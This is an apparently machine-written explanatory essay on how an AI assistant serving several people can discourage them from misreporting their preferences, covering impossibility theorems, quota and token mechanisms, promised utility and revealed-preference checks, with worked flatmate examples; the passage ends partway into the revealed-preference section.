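# Repeated interaction and reputation as checks on people who misreport their preferences to an AI assistant

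## Why people misreport preferences to a shared assistant, and what repetition adds

An AI assistant that serves several people, such as a household, a project team or a committee, has to learn what each of them wants before it can choose for them, and it learns this mostly from what they tell it. When a decision depends on what people say they want, they have a reason to say whatever will get them the outcome they prefer. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies decision rules for people with private information, deals with this problem.

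Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, let an assistant settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether to turn the heating on tonight or whether a friend may stay over. When they disagree, the assistant asks each of them how much they care, from 0 to 10, and sides with the higher number. Tonight Ana wants the heating on and cares at about 3, while Ben wants it off and cares at about 6. If both answer truthfully, Ben gets his way, which is the better result for the two of them together. But neither is penalized for exaggerating, so Ana can say 7 to get her way, and Ben, expecting this, can say 10. After a few evenings both say 10 whatever the question, and the assistant has to flip a coin. If each person's true strength of feeling is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, independently of the other's, siding with whoever truly cares more satisfies a preference of average strength 6.7,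 compared with 5 for a coin flip.

An assistant's principals are the people it acts for. A principal's report is what they tell the assistant about their preferences, and the mechanism is the announced rule that turns reports into decisions. Ana's 7 is an inflated report because she claims a stronger preference than she has.

### One assistant, several principals

When an assistant serves only one person, that person has little reason to misreport their preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as players in a game with identical payoffs, where only the person knows what they value. Any mistake the robot makes about the person's wishes lowers the person's reward too, so the person gains by teaching it well.

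*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people. One assistant acts for $N$ principals, and each principal $i$ has a private reward function $R_i$, which assigns a value to everything the assistant might do. The assistant tries to maximize an aggregate $W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$, such as the sum of the rewards or the reward of the worst-off principal. It cannot see the $R_i$ and must infer them from what the principals show it. Each principal chooses what to show to maximize their own $R_i$, given what the others show. Because the principals and the assistant have different objectives, the game is no longer fully cooperative.

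A principal can exploit the gap by exaggerating. Suppose the assistant sets a thermostat to the average of two requests, and Ana wants 22 degrees while Ben wants 18. Honest requests give 20, but if Ana expects Ben to ask for 18, she can ask for 26 and get 22. Fickinger and colleagues derived the same compensating move against a widely used family of algorithms that learn from demonstrations by matching their average features. They also showed that a principal can compute it quickly, so the assistant can't rely on good lies being hard to work out. An earlier workshop paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), reports a small simulation with two people and one robot. The second person did best by acting naturally with one partner but did better by misleading the robot when the partner had different tastes, so whether misreporting helps depends on the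 other person's preferences.

Current assistants are poorly equipped to serve several people at once, even when nobody lies. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on tasks with several simulated users. The interfaces had no separate slots for different people, so everyone's labeled messages had to go into a single user turn. Most models followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The benchmark fixes each user's priority in advance, so no one could gain influence by exaggerating. It measures how well a model follows a given rule for serving several people, which any defense against misreporting would need.

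### What a single decision rules out

The best-known limit on truthful decision rules is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give it in this form. Take a voting rule that always returns exactly one winner, for three or more alternatives, and that lets voters hold any preferences whatever. Then at least one of the following is true of it:

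- It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favorite wins in every case.
- It is imposing: at least one alternative never wins, however people vote.
- It is manipulable: in some situation at least one voter does better by misreporting.

Their example uses plurality voting, with ties going to the alphabetically earlier option. One voter ranks *a* first and another ranks *b* first. The third voter prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter votes honestly, the three options tie and *a* wins, which is that voter's worst result. Ranking *b* first instead makes *b* win.

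When an assistant is choosing one restaurant out of three, the theorem rules out any fixed strategyproof rule that uses neither chance nor a dictator. A rule is strategyproof if honesty is always every principal's best policy, whatever the others say. Replacing ballots with free conversation doesn't help. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves more generally that, whatever a game's format, only a trivial game can guarantee every player a single best move regardless of what the players want.

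The theorem's conditions also suggest ways to avoid its conclusion. Randomizing the choice helps little, because a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that depend on at most one voter's report and rules that allow at most two possible winners. Restricting the preferences people can have helps more. For example, if every principal has an ideal temperature and likes settings less the further they are from it, choosing the middle request is strategyproof when the number of requests is odd. Payments can also work, by charging each person for the cost their report imposes on others, but flatmates and colleagues rarely want an assistant that charges them.

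The heating question has only two answers, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to it. A rule such as "heating on only if both want it" is strategyproof, but it ignores strength of feeling, and a second group of results shows that this is hard to avoid. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) covers any number of alternatives, including two. It replaces strategyproofness with a weaker requirement, that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest. It also requires efficiency, meaning that no other rule would give every principal at least as much on average and someone more. If every combination of strengths is possible, only dictatorship meets both requirements. The proof uses what the paper calls extremization. An efficient rule must maximize some weighted sum of the reported values.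 Under such a rule, a principal with no more than half the total weight never loses by reporting the maximum for their favorite option and the minimum for their least favorite, and gains on average if the others are honest. Ana and Ben use this strategy when they always say 10.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, studied yes-or-no choices in which the principals' values are independent and the rule must treat everyone alike. For honesty to be best on average, a principal must expect the same chance of a "yes" whatever strength of support they claim. If one claim gave a higher chance, every supporter would make it. With two principals, no truthful rule of this kind beats the better of two simple ones, which are to act if either wants it or to act only if both do. With three or more, a rule that also uses the reported intensities can sometimes do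 better than any rule that counts only yeses and noes. In the paper's example, two principals stand to gain 10 or lose 100 and a third to gain or lose 1. Unanimity, the best rule that counts only yeses and noes, yields an expected total benefit of about 2.6, while a rule that also uses intensities yields about 5. The gain comes from giving more influence to the people who usually have more at stake. Principals still can't raise their average influence by exaggerating, and the rule works only if its designer knows in advance how each person's values are distributed.

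Researchers who train language models on many people's preferences have run into the same limits. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that conventional preference-learning algorithms are not strategyproof, and its own method guarantees only a cap on how much a group can gain by misreporting. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) treats combining conflicting preferences as partly a problem of mechanism design.

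### Three ways to misreport

Inflation means overstating the strength of a preference while reporting its direction truthfully. It is the natural way to lie when the assistant sides with whoever reports the stronger preference.

Sign reversal means reporting the opposite of what you want. In a single yes-or-no choice under any sensible rule, it is pointless because it makes the unwanted outcome more likely. Repetition can make it useful if, for example, the assistant compensates whoever loses today with extra weight tomorrow. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the window shut, and Ana knows that Ben will insist on it. If she says she wants it open, she still gets the shut window she wanted, and the assistant gives her extra weight tomorrow because it thinks she lost.

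Strategic silence means withholding a preference or a relevant fact. For example, a colleague who would rather meet on Tuesday does not mention being free on Friday. Silence is the hardest of these forms of misreporting to catch because it leaves no false statement for later evidence to contradict. It also hurts the group. In the scheduling test of Yang and colleagues, the best model found a valid meeting time in 85.2% of cases when participants fully disclosed their availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Those participants were simulated and held back by design, so the test measured the effect of silence but not how often real people would choose it.

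### What a long relationship supplies

An assistant that serves the same people for months has four things that it lacks in a single decision.

- It has many reports from the same principal to compare with one another. One "10 out of 10" may well be true. Fifty in a row, on matters from the heating to the houseplants, are hard to believe. The assistant can also limit in advance how often anyone may claim a 10, which is a quota.
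- It has a long run of other people's reports. If seven members of a team regularly call early meetings a mild nuisance and the eighth regularly calls them a disaster, the eighth may be exaggerating, or may have small children.
- It can look at behavior and outcomes, including what people choose when they are doing their own work. Ben said he badly needed the car on Saturday, and the car never left the garage.
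- It controls future influence. An assistant that has caught Ana inflating can give her next reports less weight.

These resources change what is possible in theory. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 theorem by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, which shows that if a group faces many independent copies of the same decision, a mechanism that links them can come close to any efficient rule, including rules that can't be achieved in a single decision. Real households and teams do not face independent copies of one decision, so the theorem's relevance to them depends largely on how well the result holds when the decisions differ.

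### Catching a lie and making it unprofitable

Detection means the assistant can tell from the evidence that a report was false, and deterrence means the principal expects to lose by making a false report. Either can exist without the other. A quota deters inflation even if the assistant never learns whether any particular 10 was sincere, because a principal who uses a 10 on something trivial has one fewer for something that matters. An assistant that discovers every exaggeration a week later but does nothing about it does not deter exaggeration.

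In repeated sales, a seller has to rely on deterrence alone to keep a buyer honest. The seller offers the same buyer a price in each round, and the buyer lies by refusing prices below what the good is worth to her, hoping for a cheaper offer later. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presents a pricing algorithm designed to discourage such refusals. The seller sees only whether she accepts or refuses, so the algorithm has to make refusal costly without proof that a refusal was dishonest.

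Deterrence can also be partial. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people posting opinions on several platforms and gives each person a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between their reported and true opinions. The penalty stands for things like damage to their reputation and the risk that their own record will contradict the claim. In the thermostat case, let Ana minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-22)^2 + \tfrac{c}{2}(x-22)^2$, where $x$ is her request, $y$ is the average of $x$ and Ben's 18, and $c$ sets the size of her penalty for lying. Her best request is $22 + 4/(1+4c)$. With $c = 0$ she asks for 26 as before, with $c = 0.25$ for 24, and with $c = 1$ for 22.8. A moderate penalty removes most of the inflation but not all of it. Fickinger and colleagues make a related argument, which they do not test, that pranksters would not have taught Microsoft's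 chatbot Tay to post racist remarks in 2016 if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones.

### Patience, regret, equilibrium and commitment

Withholding future influence works only on people who care about the future. Economists measure how much someone cares with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where a benefit $k$ rounds away is worth $\gamma^k$ times as much as the same benefit now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, winning the next decision is worth 90% as much as winning this one, and winning the tenth from now is worth about 35%. A patient principal, such as a flatmate on a long lease, has a $\gamma$ close to 1, while an impatient one, such as a flatmate moving out on Friday, has a lower $\gamma$.

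The effective horizon is the sum of these weights over all rounds. If the relationship has no fixed end, the sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose one inflated report wins Ana something worth 4, the assistant catches half of such reports, and being caught leaves her worse off by 1 in every later round. Her expected loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Since she gains 4 from the lie, she benefits from it only at the lower value of $\gamma$.

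Regret measures the total loss from misreporting and learning against a stated benchmark, usually what the mechanism could have achieved with truthful reports. Ana and Ben's coin flips fall short by about 1.7 per disagreement, or 170 over a hundred. That regret is linear, because the loss per round never shrinks. If the total grew only with the square root of the number of rounds, the loss per round would go to zero, and the regret would be sublinear. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) shows that a seller cannot guarantee sublinear regret unless the buyer discounts the future sufficiently. A very patient buyer can refuse fair prices for a long time so that the seller learns to offer a low one. Patience therefore makes a long deception worthwhile, even though it also makes a threat of lost influence effective. These models usually let only the buyer discount;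 *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) justifies this by observing that in markets such as online advertising sellers are far more willing to wait. An organization that runs an assistant for years may resemble such a seller.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Both flatmates always saying 10 is an equilibrium, because if Ben says 10, Ana only hurts herself by saying 3. So an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Conitzer and Walsh point out that truth-telling in equilibrium is also a weaker property than strategyproofness. It makes honesty best on average over what the others might report, but a principal who knew their actual reports might still do better by lying.

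Commitment, finally, is the assumption that the assistant announces its rule first and then keeps to it, and that the principals plan accordingly. The pricing models include this assumption, since the buyer responds to an algorithm that the seller has already fixed. Suppose the assistant has announced that anyone caught inflating loses the next three decisions. It catches Ana, and the next decision is whether her sick mother may stay the week. An assistant that maximized the flatmates' joint welfare would now waive the penalty, and if Ana foresees this, the penalty does not deter her. An assistant may also fail to apply its rule consistently. Yang and colleagues found that several strong language models applied even an explicit rule less reliably as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score for guarding restricted information against unauthorized users fell from 99.7 in the first round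 to 91.1 in the tenth.

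## Theory: limiting how often a person can claim to care strongly

An assistant that can't tell whether a "10 out of 10" is sincere can still limit how often each person can give one. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) showed how much such a limit can achieve in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, the long version of the 2007 article that Kikuchi and Koriyama cite. The paper's simplest example has two people and one yes-or-no choice.

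### One strong claim for two questions

Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to turn the heating on. Each values having it on at 2, 1, −1 or −2, where the sign shows whether they want it on and the size shows how strongly they care. All four values are equally likely, and Ana's does not depend on Ben's. The rule that maximizes their combined value is to add the two values, turn the heating on if the total is positive, leave it off if the total is negative, and flip a coin if it is zero, so when they disagree, the one with the stronger preference gets their way.

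Suppose Ana's value is 1 and Ben reports truthfully. If she reports 1, she gets her way whenever Ben also wants the heating on, half the time when he is mildly against it, and never when he is strongly against it, for an overall chance of 5/8. If she reports 2, the chance rises to 7/8. As with the 0-to-10 scale, neither of them ever loses by overstating, so both do it, and the rule turns into an ordinary vote with a coin flip for ties. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that this vote is the best truthful rule that treats both people and both options alike. But when the two disagree and one cares strongly while the other cares mildly, the coin flip favors the person who cares less half the time.

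Now add a second question, whether a friend may stay over, with values drawn in the same way. The assistant requires each of them to attach a 2 to one question and a 1 to the other, leaves them free to choose the signs, and applies the same rule to each question. (Giving each person three votes, with at least one to be cast on each question, comes to the same thing.)

If Ana cares strongly about the heating and mildly about the guest, swapping her two claims would leave her worse off. As far as she knows, Ben's strong claim is equally likely to fall on either question, so her own strong claim wins with probability 7/8 and her mild one with probability 5/8. Her expected value is $2 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 1 \times \tfrac{5}{8} = 2.375$ if she is honest and 2.125 if she swaps. If she cares equally about both questions, her expected value is the same wherever she puts her strong claim, and she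 can choose at random.

To find the new error rate, take a question on which the two disagree in both sign and strength. What happens depends on how each of them feels about the other question:

- If each of them has one strong and one mild preference, both report truthfully and the right person wins.
- If only Ben does, Ana places her strong claim at random. Half the time the two claims then match in size, and the coin that settles the matter is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 1/4. The same holds with the names exchanged.
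- If neither does, both place their strong claims at random and the result is wrong half the time.

These four cases, including the exchanged one, are equally likely, so the average error rate is $\tfrac{1}{4}(0 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{4}$, compared with 1/2 for separate votes. Preferences differ in both sign and strength on a quarter of all questions, so the overall share of wrong decisions falls from 1/8 to 1/16.

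The improvement comes from asking people "which of these matters more to you?", which requires at least two decisions. Each person compares only their own feelings, so the assistant never has to work out whether Ana's 2 reflects the same strength of feeling as Ben's.

### Linking many decisions

With $K$ questions of this kind, the assistant can have each person mark exactly half of them as strong. Some misreporting remains because people's true feelings rarely split that evenly. Over 100 questions, a person's number of strong preferences differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so they have to misstate the strength of about 4 preferences. The share of preferences they misstate shrinks as $K$ grows.

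Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem extends this to any number of principals and any finite set of options and preferences. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that principal $i$ has preference $v$ on any one decision. Over $K$ decisions the principal must report $v$ exactly $K \cdot P_i(v)$ times, with rounding where needed. The mechanism then takes each decision separately and applies a target rule $f$ to the reports on it, where $f$ can be any efficient rule. As $K$ grows, the following hold:

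- There is an equilibrium in which everyone is as truthful as the quota permits, and the chance that a given decision differs from the one $f$ would have made with full information goes to zero.
- A principal who is as truthful as the quota permits receives an average utility that approaches what $f$ would give them, whatever the others do.
- Every equilibrium approaches those same utilities.

This result depends mostly on the guarantee to an honest principal. Ben's reports have to match his quota, and he can't tailor them to Ana's feelings because he doesn't know them. To Ana, his reports look like draws from the known distribution whether or not he is lying. So if she is honest, she gets what $f$ would give her, except on the few decisions where the quota makes her misreport. Ben has the same protection. Since $f$ is efficient, one of them can do better than this only if the other does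 worse, and the other can always prevent that by being honest. With three or more principals, the assistant also has to check their reports jointly, because some of them might coordinate.

Of the many ways to fill the quota, a principal does best by being as truthful as possible, because $f$ is efficient. Any avoidable lie amounts to shuffling true preferences among decisions, such as reporting Tuesday's feelings on Friday and Friday's on Tuesday. A shuffle leaves the frequency of each report unchanged, so the other principals fare as well as before on average. If Ana gained from it, a rule with the shuffle built in would make her better off and nobody worse off, so $f$ would not have been efficient.

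The published article described this behavior slightly wrongly, defining an approximately truthful principal as one who lies on as few decisions as the quota allows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gave a counterexample. Suppose the quota lets Ana order one mild, one medium and one hot curry over three evenings, and she wants mild, mild and medium. She could lie only once, by ordering hot on the second evening. But if a dinner is worth 10 to her when it is just right, 6 when it is one step too hot and 0 when it is two steps too hot, then ordering mild, hot, medium gives her 20, while ordering mild, medium, hot gives her 22, so she prefers to lie twice. The corrected definition allows up to $m-1$ times as many lies as the quota makes unavoidable, where $m$ is the number of possible preferences. The share of lies still goes to zero as $K$ grows,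 and the theorem holds with this looser bound. The original definition was correct for the case with only two levels, strong and mild.

Some of the theorem's assumptions suit a shared assistant badly. Preferences must be independent from one decision to the next, but cold evenings come in runs, so a principal who wants the heating on one evening is likely to want it on the next. Total utility must be the sum of the utilities from separate decisions, which excludes a principal who wants the guest only if the heating is on. The designer must also know how often each principal has each preference, and the decisions must be copies of one another. Jackson and Sonnenschein relax this last condition by grouping similar decisions and setting a quota within each group, which works if every group is large. They acknowledge that little is known in general about linking a few dissimilar decisions.

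### How many decisions are enough

The original result concerns the limit of very many decisions, and a household makes only so many. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, supplied guarantees for a finite number. In their version of the mechanism, a principal may split a report, for instance 70% strong and 30% mild, as long as the reports average out to the quota. Write $q_i$ for principal $i$'s quota, $\hat{p}_i$ for the frequencies with which their true preferences turned out to occur, and $m_i$ for the number of preferences they might have. The mechanism then has an equilibrium in which

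$$\text{average decision error} \;\le\; \sum_i (m_i - 1)\,\lVert q_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert .$$

The error on a decision is roughly the chance that it differs from what the target rule prescribes. The distance $\lVert q_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert$ is the smallest share of reports that the principal would have to falsify to meet the quota. The factor $m_i - 1$ allows for the chain of lies in the curry example, and Ball and Kattwinkel proved that no other way of linking the decisions can lower it in general. If the quotas equal the true probabilities, the expected error is at most

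$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{K}} \sum_i (m_i - 1)^{3/2}.$$

They illustrate this with a regulator who sets a prescription quota for a doctor who tends to overprescribe painkillers. If the doctor has 100 patients and either prescribes the painkiller or doesn't, at most five patients on average receive the wrong treatment.

The bound is much weaker when principals have many possible preferences. For two principals with two possible preferences each, 400 decisions guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. The same guarantee takes 10,800 decisions with four possible preferences each, as in the heating example, and 400,000 with eleven, as on a scale from 0 to 10. An assistant that limits strong claims should therefore ask a yes-or-no question, such as "does this matter a lot to you?", rather than ask for a rating from 0 to 10.

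These figures are guarantees for every target rule of the right kind, and results for particular problems can be far better. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a single object, such as a shared car, that each of two people values at 1 or 10 with equal probability. Assigning it by coin flip yields an average value of 5.5, and assigning it with full knowledge of both people's values yields 7.75. The best way of linking two such decisions yields 7.19, three quarters of the possible gain, and linking six yields 7.69. For problems like this one, a week of shared decisions might be enough to achieve most of the gain.

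A quota can support only some target rules. Ball and Kattwinkel showed that the condition a rule must meet is cyclical monotonicity. For a single principal, let $x(\theta)$ be the decision the rule makes when the principal has preference $\theta$, and let $u(x,\theta)$ be its worth to them. The rule is cyclically monotone if, for every list of possible preferences $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_J$, with $\theta_{J+1}$ standing for $\theta_1$,

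$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} u(x(\theta_j), \theta_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} u(x(\theta_{j+1}), \theta_j).$$

Under this condition, a principal can't gain by swapping reports among their own preferences in a cycle. With several principals, each one's utilities are averaged over what the others report. A rule that gives Ana the car on the days she needs it most meets the condition, but one that gives it to her on the days she needs it least, perhaps to encourage her to ride a bike, does not. She would swap her reports for the two kinds of day, and she would stay within the quota because her totals would be the same.

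Economists already knew that payments can make a rule work in a single decision exactly when the rule satisfies cyclical monotonicity. Over many decisions, a quota can therefore replace money, and Ball and Kattwinkel proved that adding money to a linking mechanism does not extend the range of rules it can approach. Every efficient rule meets the condition, and so do some rules that are not efficient for the principals. This is useful to an assistant that also has to consider the neighbors.

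### Knowing what the other person will say

Ball and Kattwinkel report that Rafael Hortala-Vallve proved in 2010 that, for any finite number of copies of a yes-or-no decision, no linking mechanism can carry out a nontrivial rule in ex-post equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, honesty stays best even for a principal who knows everyone else's preferences. The positive results above do not guarantee honesty under that condition.

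The two-question example shows how such knowledge undermines a quota. Suppose Ana knows that Ben also wants the heating on tonight but does not want her friend to stay. She cares strongly about the heating and mildly about the friend. The heating will be on whatever she says, so she does better to use her strong claim on the friend. Flatmates often know each other this well, and colleagues who have just left the same meeting may know each other's views exactly.

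Quotas protect against misreporting based on beliefs about how the other person leans in general, but not against misreporting by someone who knows how the other will vote on a particular issue. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, two people vote for left, center or right on a series of issues, and a left vote and a right vote together produce center. Without quotas, a voter who wants center but expects the other to lean right has reason to vote left to offset it. If each must cast a third of their votes for each option, the other voter's votes can't lean right overall, so the first voter no longer has that reason to vote left.

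### When the quota is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the quota being close to the true rate. Suppose the assistant lets Ana mark half of her requests as strong, but she feels strongly about 60% of them. She then has to understate at least one request in ten, and more decisions don't help, because the gap between the quota and the true rate stays the same. Ball and Kattwinkel bound the long-run error by $(m_i - 1)$ times this gap, summed over the principals, so a small misjudgment causes only a small error. For example, if the regulator's quota underestimates a large practice's need for painkillers by one percentage point, fewer than 2% of patients receive the wrong treatment.

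If the quota is a range, say 40 to 60 strong claims in a hundred, a principal who gains from strong claims will use all 60. If the quota is instead based on the frequencies observed in a trial period, when reports have no effect on decisions, a principal who expects this will exaggerate during the trial to get a looser quota. Ball and Kattwinkel proved for a single principal that no linking mechanism, including these, can approach the same rule for all distributions in even a small neighborhood, unless the rule always gives the principal one of their favorite decisions anyway. This matters for assistants that adapt to their users, because if this year's requests determine next year's quota, Ana has a reason to call everything urgent this year.

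Jackson and Sonnenschein propose a variant that uses rankings to avoid part of the problem. People vote on all $K$ questions and then rank them by importance, and a tied vote goes to whoever ranked the question higher. The assistant needs to know only that each person's feelings run equally strong in both directions, not how strong they tend to be. But because the method compares Ana's most important tenth of the questions with Ben's most important tenth, it can't account for one of them caring more about everything.

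If the designer could charge Ana for the car, the designer would not need to know how often she values it highly. If she values it at 1 on some days and 10 on others, any price in between leads her to take it only on the days she values it at 10, however many there are. But to set that price, the designer must know roughly what the car is worth to her, which a quota does not require. Ball and Kattwinkel describe a related 2014 result by Alexander Frankel about a person who makes a series of choices on someone else's behalf. If the designer knows how often each situation arises but little about what the chooser wants, limits resembling quotas give the best worst-case outcome.

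### Tokens and promises

An assistant can imitate prices without charging anyone money. It could give each flatmate 100 tokens a month, let them bid on the decisions they care about, and deduct each winning bid from the winner's balance. The tokens are worthless outside the flat, so the winner gives up only some influence over later decisions. Ball and Kattwinkel summarize a 2021 paper in which Gorokh and colleagues showed that an artificial currency of this kind can approximate mechanisms that use real money. The remaining losses and incentives to misreport depend on how long the relationship lasts.

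Alessandra Casella's storable votes, an early version of the same idea, let a voter who abstains today cast two votes next time. Jackson and Sonnenschein compare this scheme with their quota, which is also a budget of votes but prevents people from putting all their votes on one question. They argue that this restriction makes the best strategy easier to find and the outcome more efficient. A looser budget would suit people whose needs are harder to predict, but it also gives them more room for tactics.

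Promised utility is a more exact form of bookkeeping. The assistant keeps a figure for each principal, which is the total discounted benefit it has undertaken to provide from now on. A principal who gets their way today gives up part of what they can expect later. Take the car again, and let the assistant hand it to Ana whenever she claims a 10. Write $W_H$ for the promise she carries into the next round after claiming 10 and $W_L$ for the promise after claiming 1, and let $\gamma$ be her discount factor. On a day when the car is worth only 1 to her, honesty requires $\gamma W_L \ge 1 + \gamma W_H$. On a day when it is worth 10, honesty requires $10 + \gamma W_H \ge \gamma W_L$. Together these give

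$$1 \;\le\; \gamma\,(W_L - W_H) \;\le\; 10 .$$

Taking the car must reduce her future benefits by between 1 and 10, just as a price would have to be between 1 and 10. The assistant can choose any reduction in that range, and it can adjust its promise of future benefits after every decision instead of waiting for totals to even out.

In 2019, Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun developed a mechanism of this kind for repeatedly allocating a resource to people who discount the future. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, its welfare loss goes to zero faster than a quota's as the discount factor approaches 1. They add that this result concerns the principals' welfare, not which decisions the mechanism makes, so it is less useful to a designer who has aims of their own. Promises are also limited, since the assistant can't owe Ana less than nothing or more than she would get from having the car every day. Someone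 who has claimed a lot may reach the lower limit and then be refused on a day when they really need the car.

### Impatience and moods that last

Jackson and Sonnenschein also let the linked decisions arrive one after another. Over twelve rounds of the heating question, each person would have to use each of the four reports exactly three times. Each person needs to know only their current preference, and an honest person tells the truth until a report runs out. The theorem still holds if the principals are patient enough. For any shortfall the designer will tolerate, there is a large enough number of decisions and, for that number, a discount factor close enough to 1 that every equilibrium stays within the shortfall.

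The order of those two conditions matters because people must be more patient for a longer quota to work. Suppose Ana can spend a strong claim tonight on something she values at 1, or save it for something worth 2 to her in $k$ rounds. If a strong claim raises her chance of winning by the same amount either way, she spends it tonight whenever $2\gamma^k < 1$. This means she spends it if the wait is at least seven rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, or at least 69 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$. An assistant could renew the quota every week to suit impatient people, but the fewer decisions a quota covers, the more often an honest person runs out of strong claims by chance.

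A discounted quota eases this conflict by counting a claim made $k$ rounds from now as only $\gamma^k$ of a claim made today. At any discount factor, waiting then gives Ana twice as much benefit per unit of her budget, so she no longer has a reason to use it early.

Correlation over time causes a different difficulty. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that if a person's preferences are correlated across decisions, honesty still secures the target utility in the limit as long as the correlation isn't perfect, but it can take many more decisions to get there. Suppose Ana has a bad back, and each evening has a 90% chance of being like the one before, whether painful or good. Over a hundred evenings, she still averages 50 painful ones, but the standard deviation is about 15, compared with 5 if the evenings were independent. For setting a quota, her hundred evenings are equivalent to about eleven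 independent ones.

When moods last, the order of reports carries information that a simple count ignores. Juan Escobar and Juuso Toikka (2013) used this information in a mechanism that, as Ball and Kattwinkel describe it, applies statistical tests to reject any history of reports that would be unlikely if the person were truthful. If someone always reports "painful" on the night of Ben's dinner party, and never the night before or after, the reports could fail such a test even if the monthly total is right. As people become more patient, the mechanism can approximate any efficient division of benefits that leaves everyone willing to take part. It requires precise knowledge of how preferences change from round to round, which is harder to get than knowledge of how often each preference occurs. Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner (2018) solved for the best mechanism with one person, one good and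 a need that persists over time. They found that a simple discounted quota is best only in the limit of great patience.

### People whose preferences are permanently unusual

The hardest case for a quota is a preference that never changes. Suppose an illness makes the cold painful for Ana every night, so she always cares strongly about heating, while most people do on half of the nights. Under the usual quota, she has to report 50 of her 100 evenings as mild, and on those evenings Ben overrules her whenever he claims to care strongly. With a quota over a thousand evenings, she would have to report 500 as mild.

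The assistant might offer a choice at the outset between an ordinary quota of 50 strong claims and a medical quota of 100, but Ben would choose the medical quota too. That single report settles his influence for all hundred evenings, and the scheme doesn't make him give up anything in return. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that if a person's preferences are perfectly correlated across decisions, the later decisions only repeat the first and linking them achieves nothing. The same is true of who is ill, so the limits of a single decision still apply to that question.

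Jackson and Sonnenschein's bargaining example shows how a quota can hurt someone whose values don't fit it. A seller and a buyer negotiate over ten items. The seller values each item at 0 or 8 and the buyer at 10 or 2, with equal probability. They trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at the price halfway between their reports, and the quota makes each of them report each value five times. A seller who values all ten items at 8 therefore has to report five of them as worth 0. She sells those at an average price of 3, losing 5 on each. Even with small gains on the other items, she ends up about 22.5 worse off than if she had not taken part. This happens to one seller in 1,024 if the values are independent across items, but to half of sellers if each seller values every item the same.

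Letting such a seller withdraw from the whole arrangement protects her, but letting sellers withdraw single items allows others to gain by misreporting. Suppose a seller values five items at 8 and five at 0. She swaps the values in her report, then withdraws the five that are really worth 8, claiming that everything is worth 8 to her and that the quota made her say otherwise. She keeps those items and sells the five worthless ones at an average of 4.5 each instead of 3. Leaving aside any items the buyer withdraws, she ends up with 62.5 instead of the 57.5 she would have got by reporting honestly. A household assistant faces the same problem whenever people can override it. Ana could call the heating a trivial matter, save her strong claim for the guest, and then turn the heating on by hand.

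Pooling different kinds of question helps some unusual people. If Ana cares strongly about heating and little about guests, noise or the car, a quota across all four lets her use her strong claims on heating and give way on the rest. Linking questions works best when preferences are negatively correlated like this. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's voting example, two questions are enough for full efficiency if everyone who cares strongly about one cares mildly about the other. Pooling doesn't help a person who has more at stake in every question. Their honest reports look the same as those of someone who exaggerates everything, and distinguishing them requires evidence that an exaggerator can't produce at will, such as a doctor's letter.

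## Theory: checking reports against behavior and audited outcomes

An assistant can use several sources of evidence to tell real need from exaggeration, and the easiest to check is the rest of the person's own record.

### What a consistent record shows

Suppose the assistant gives Ana 10 points a week to spend on one of three things, at prices that change from week to week.

| Week | Car | Guest | Quiet evening | Ana takes |
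|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | Car |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | Guest |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 | Quiet evening |

In week $t$, Ana faces prices $p^t$ and takes $x^t$, so she spends $p^t \cdot x^t$. If another choice $x^s$ would have cost no more ($p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$), she has revealed that she likes $x^t$ at least as much as $x^s$. If it would have cost strictly less, she has revealed a strict preference, because she could have had $x^s$ with points left over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, Ana has not directly revealed a strict preference for $x^s$ over $x^t$.

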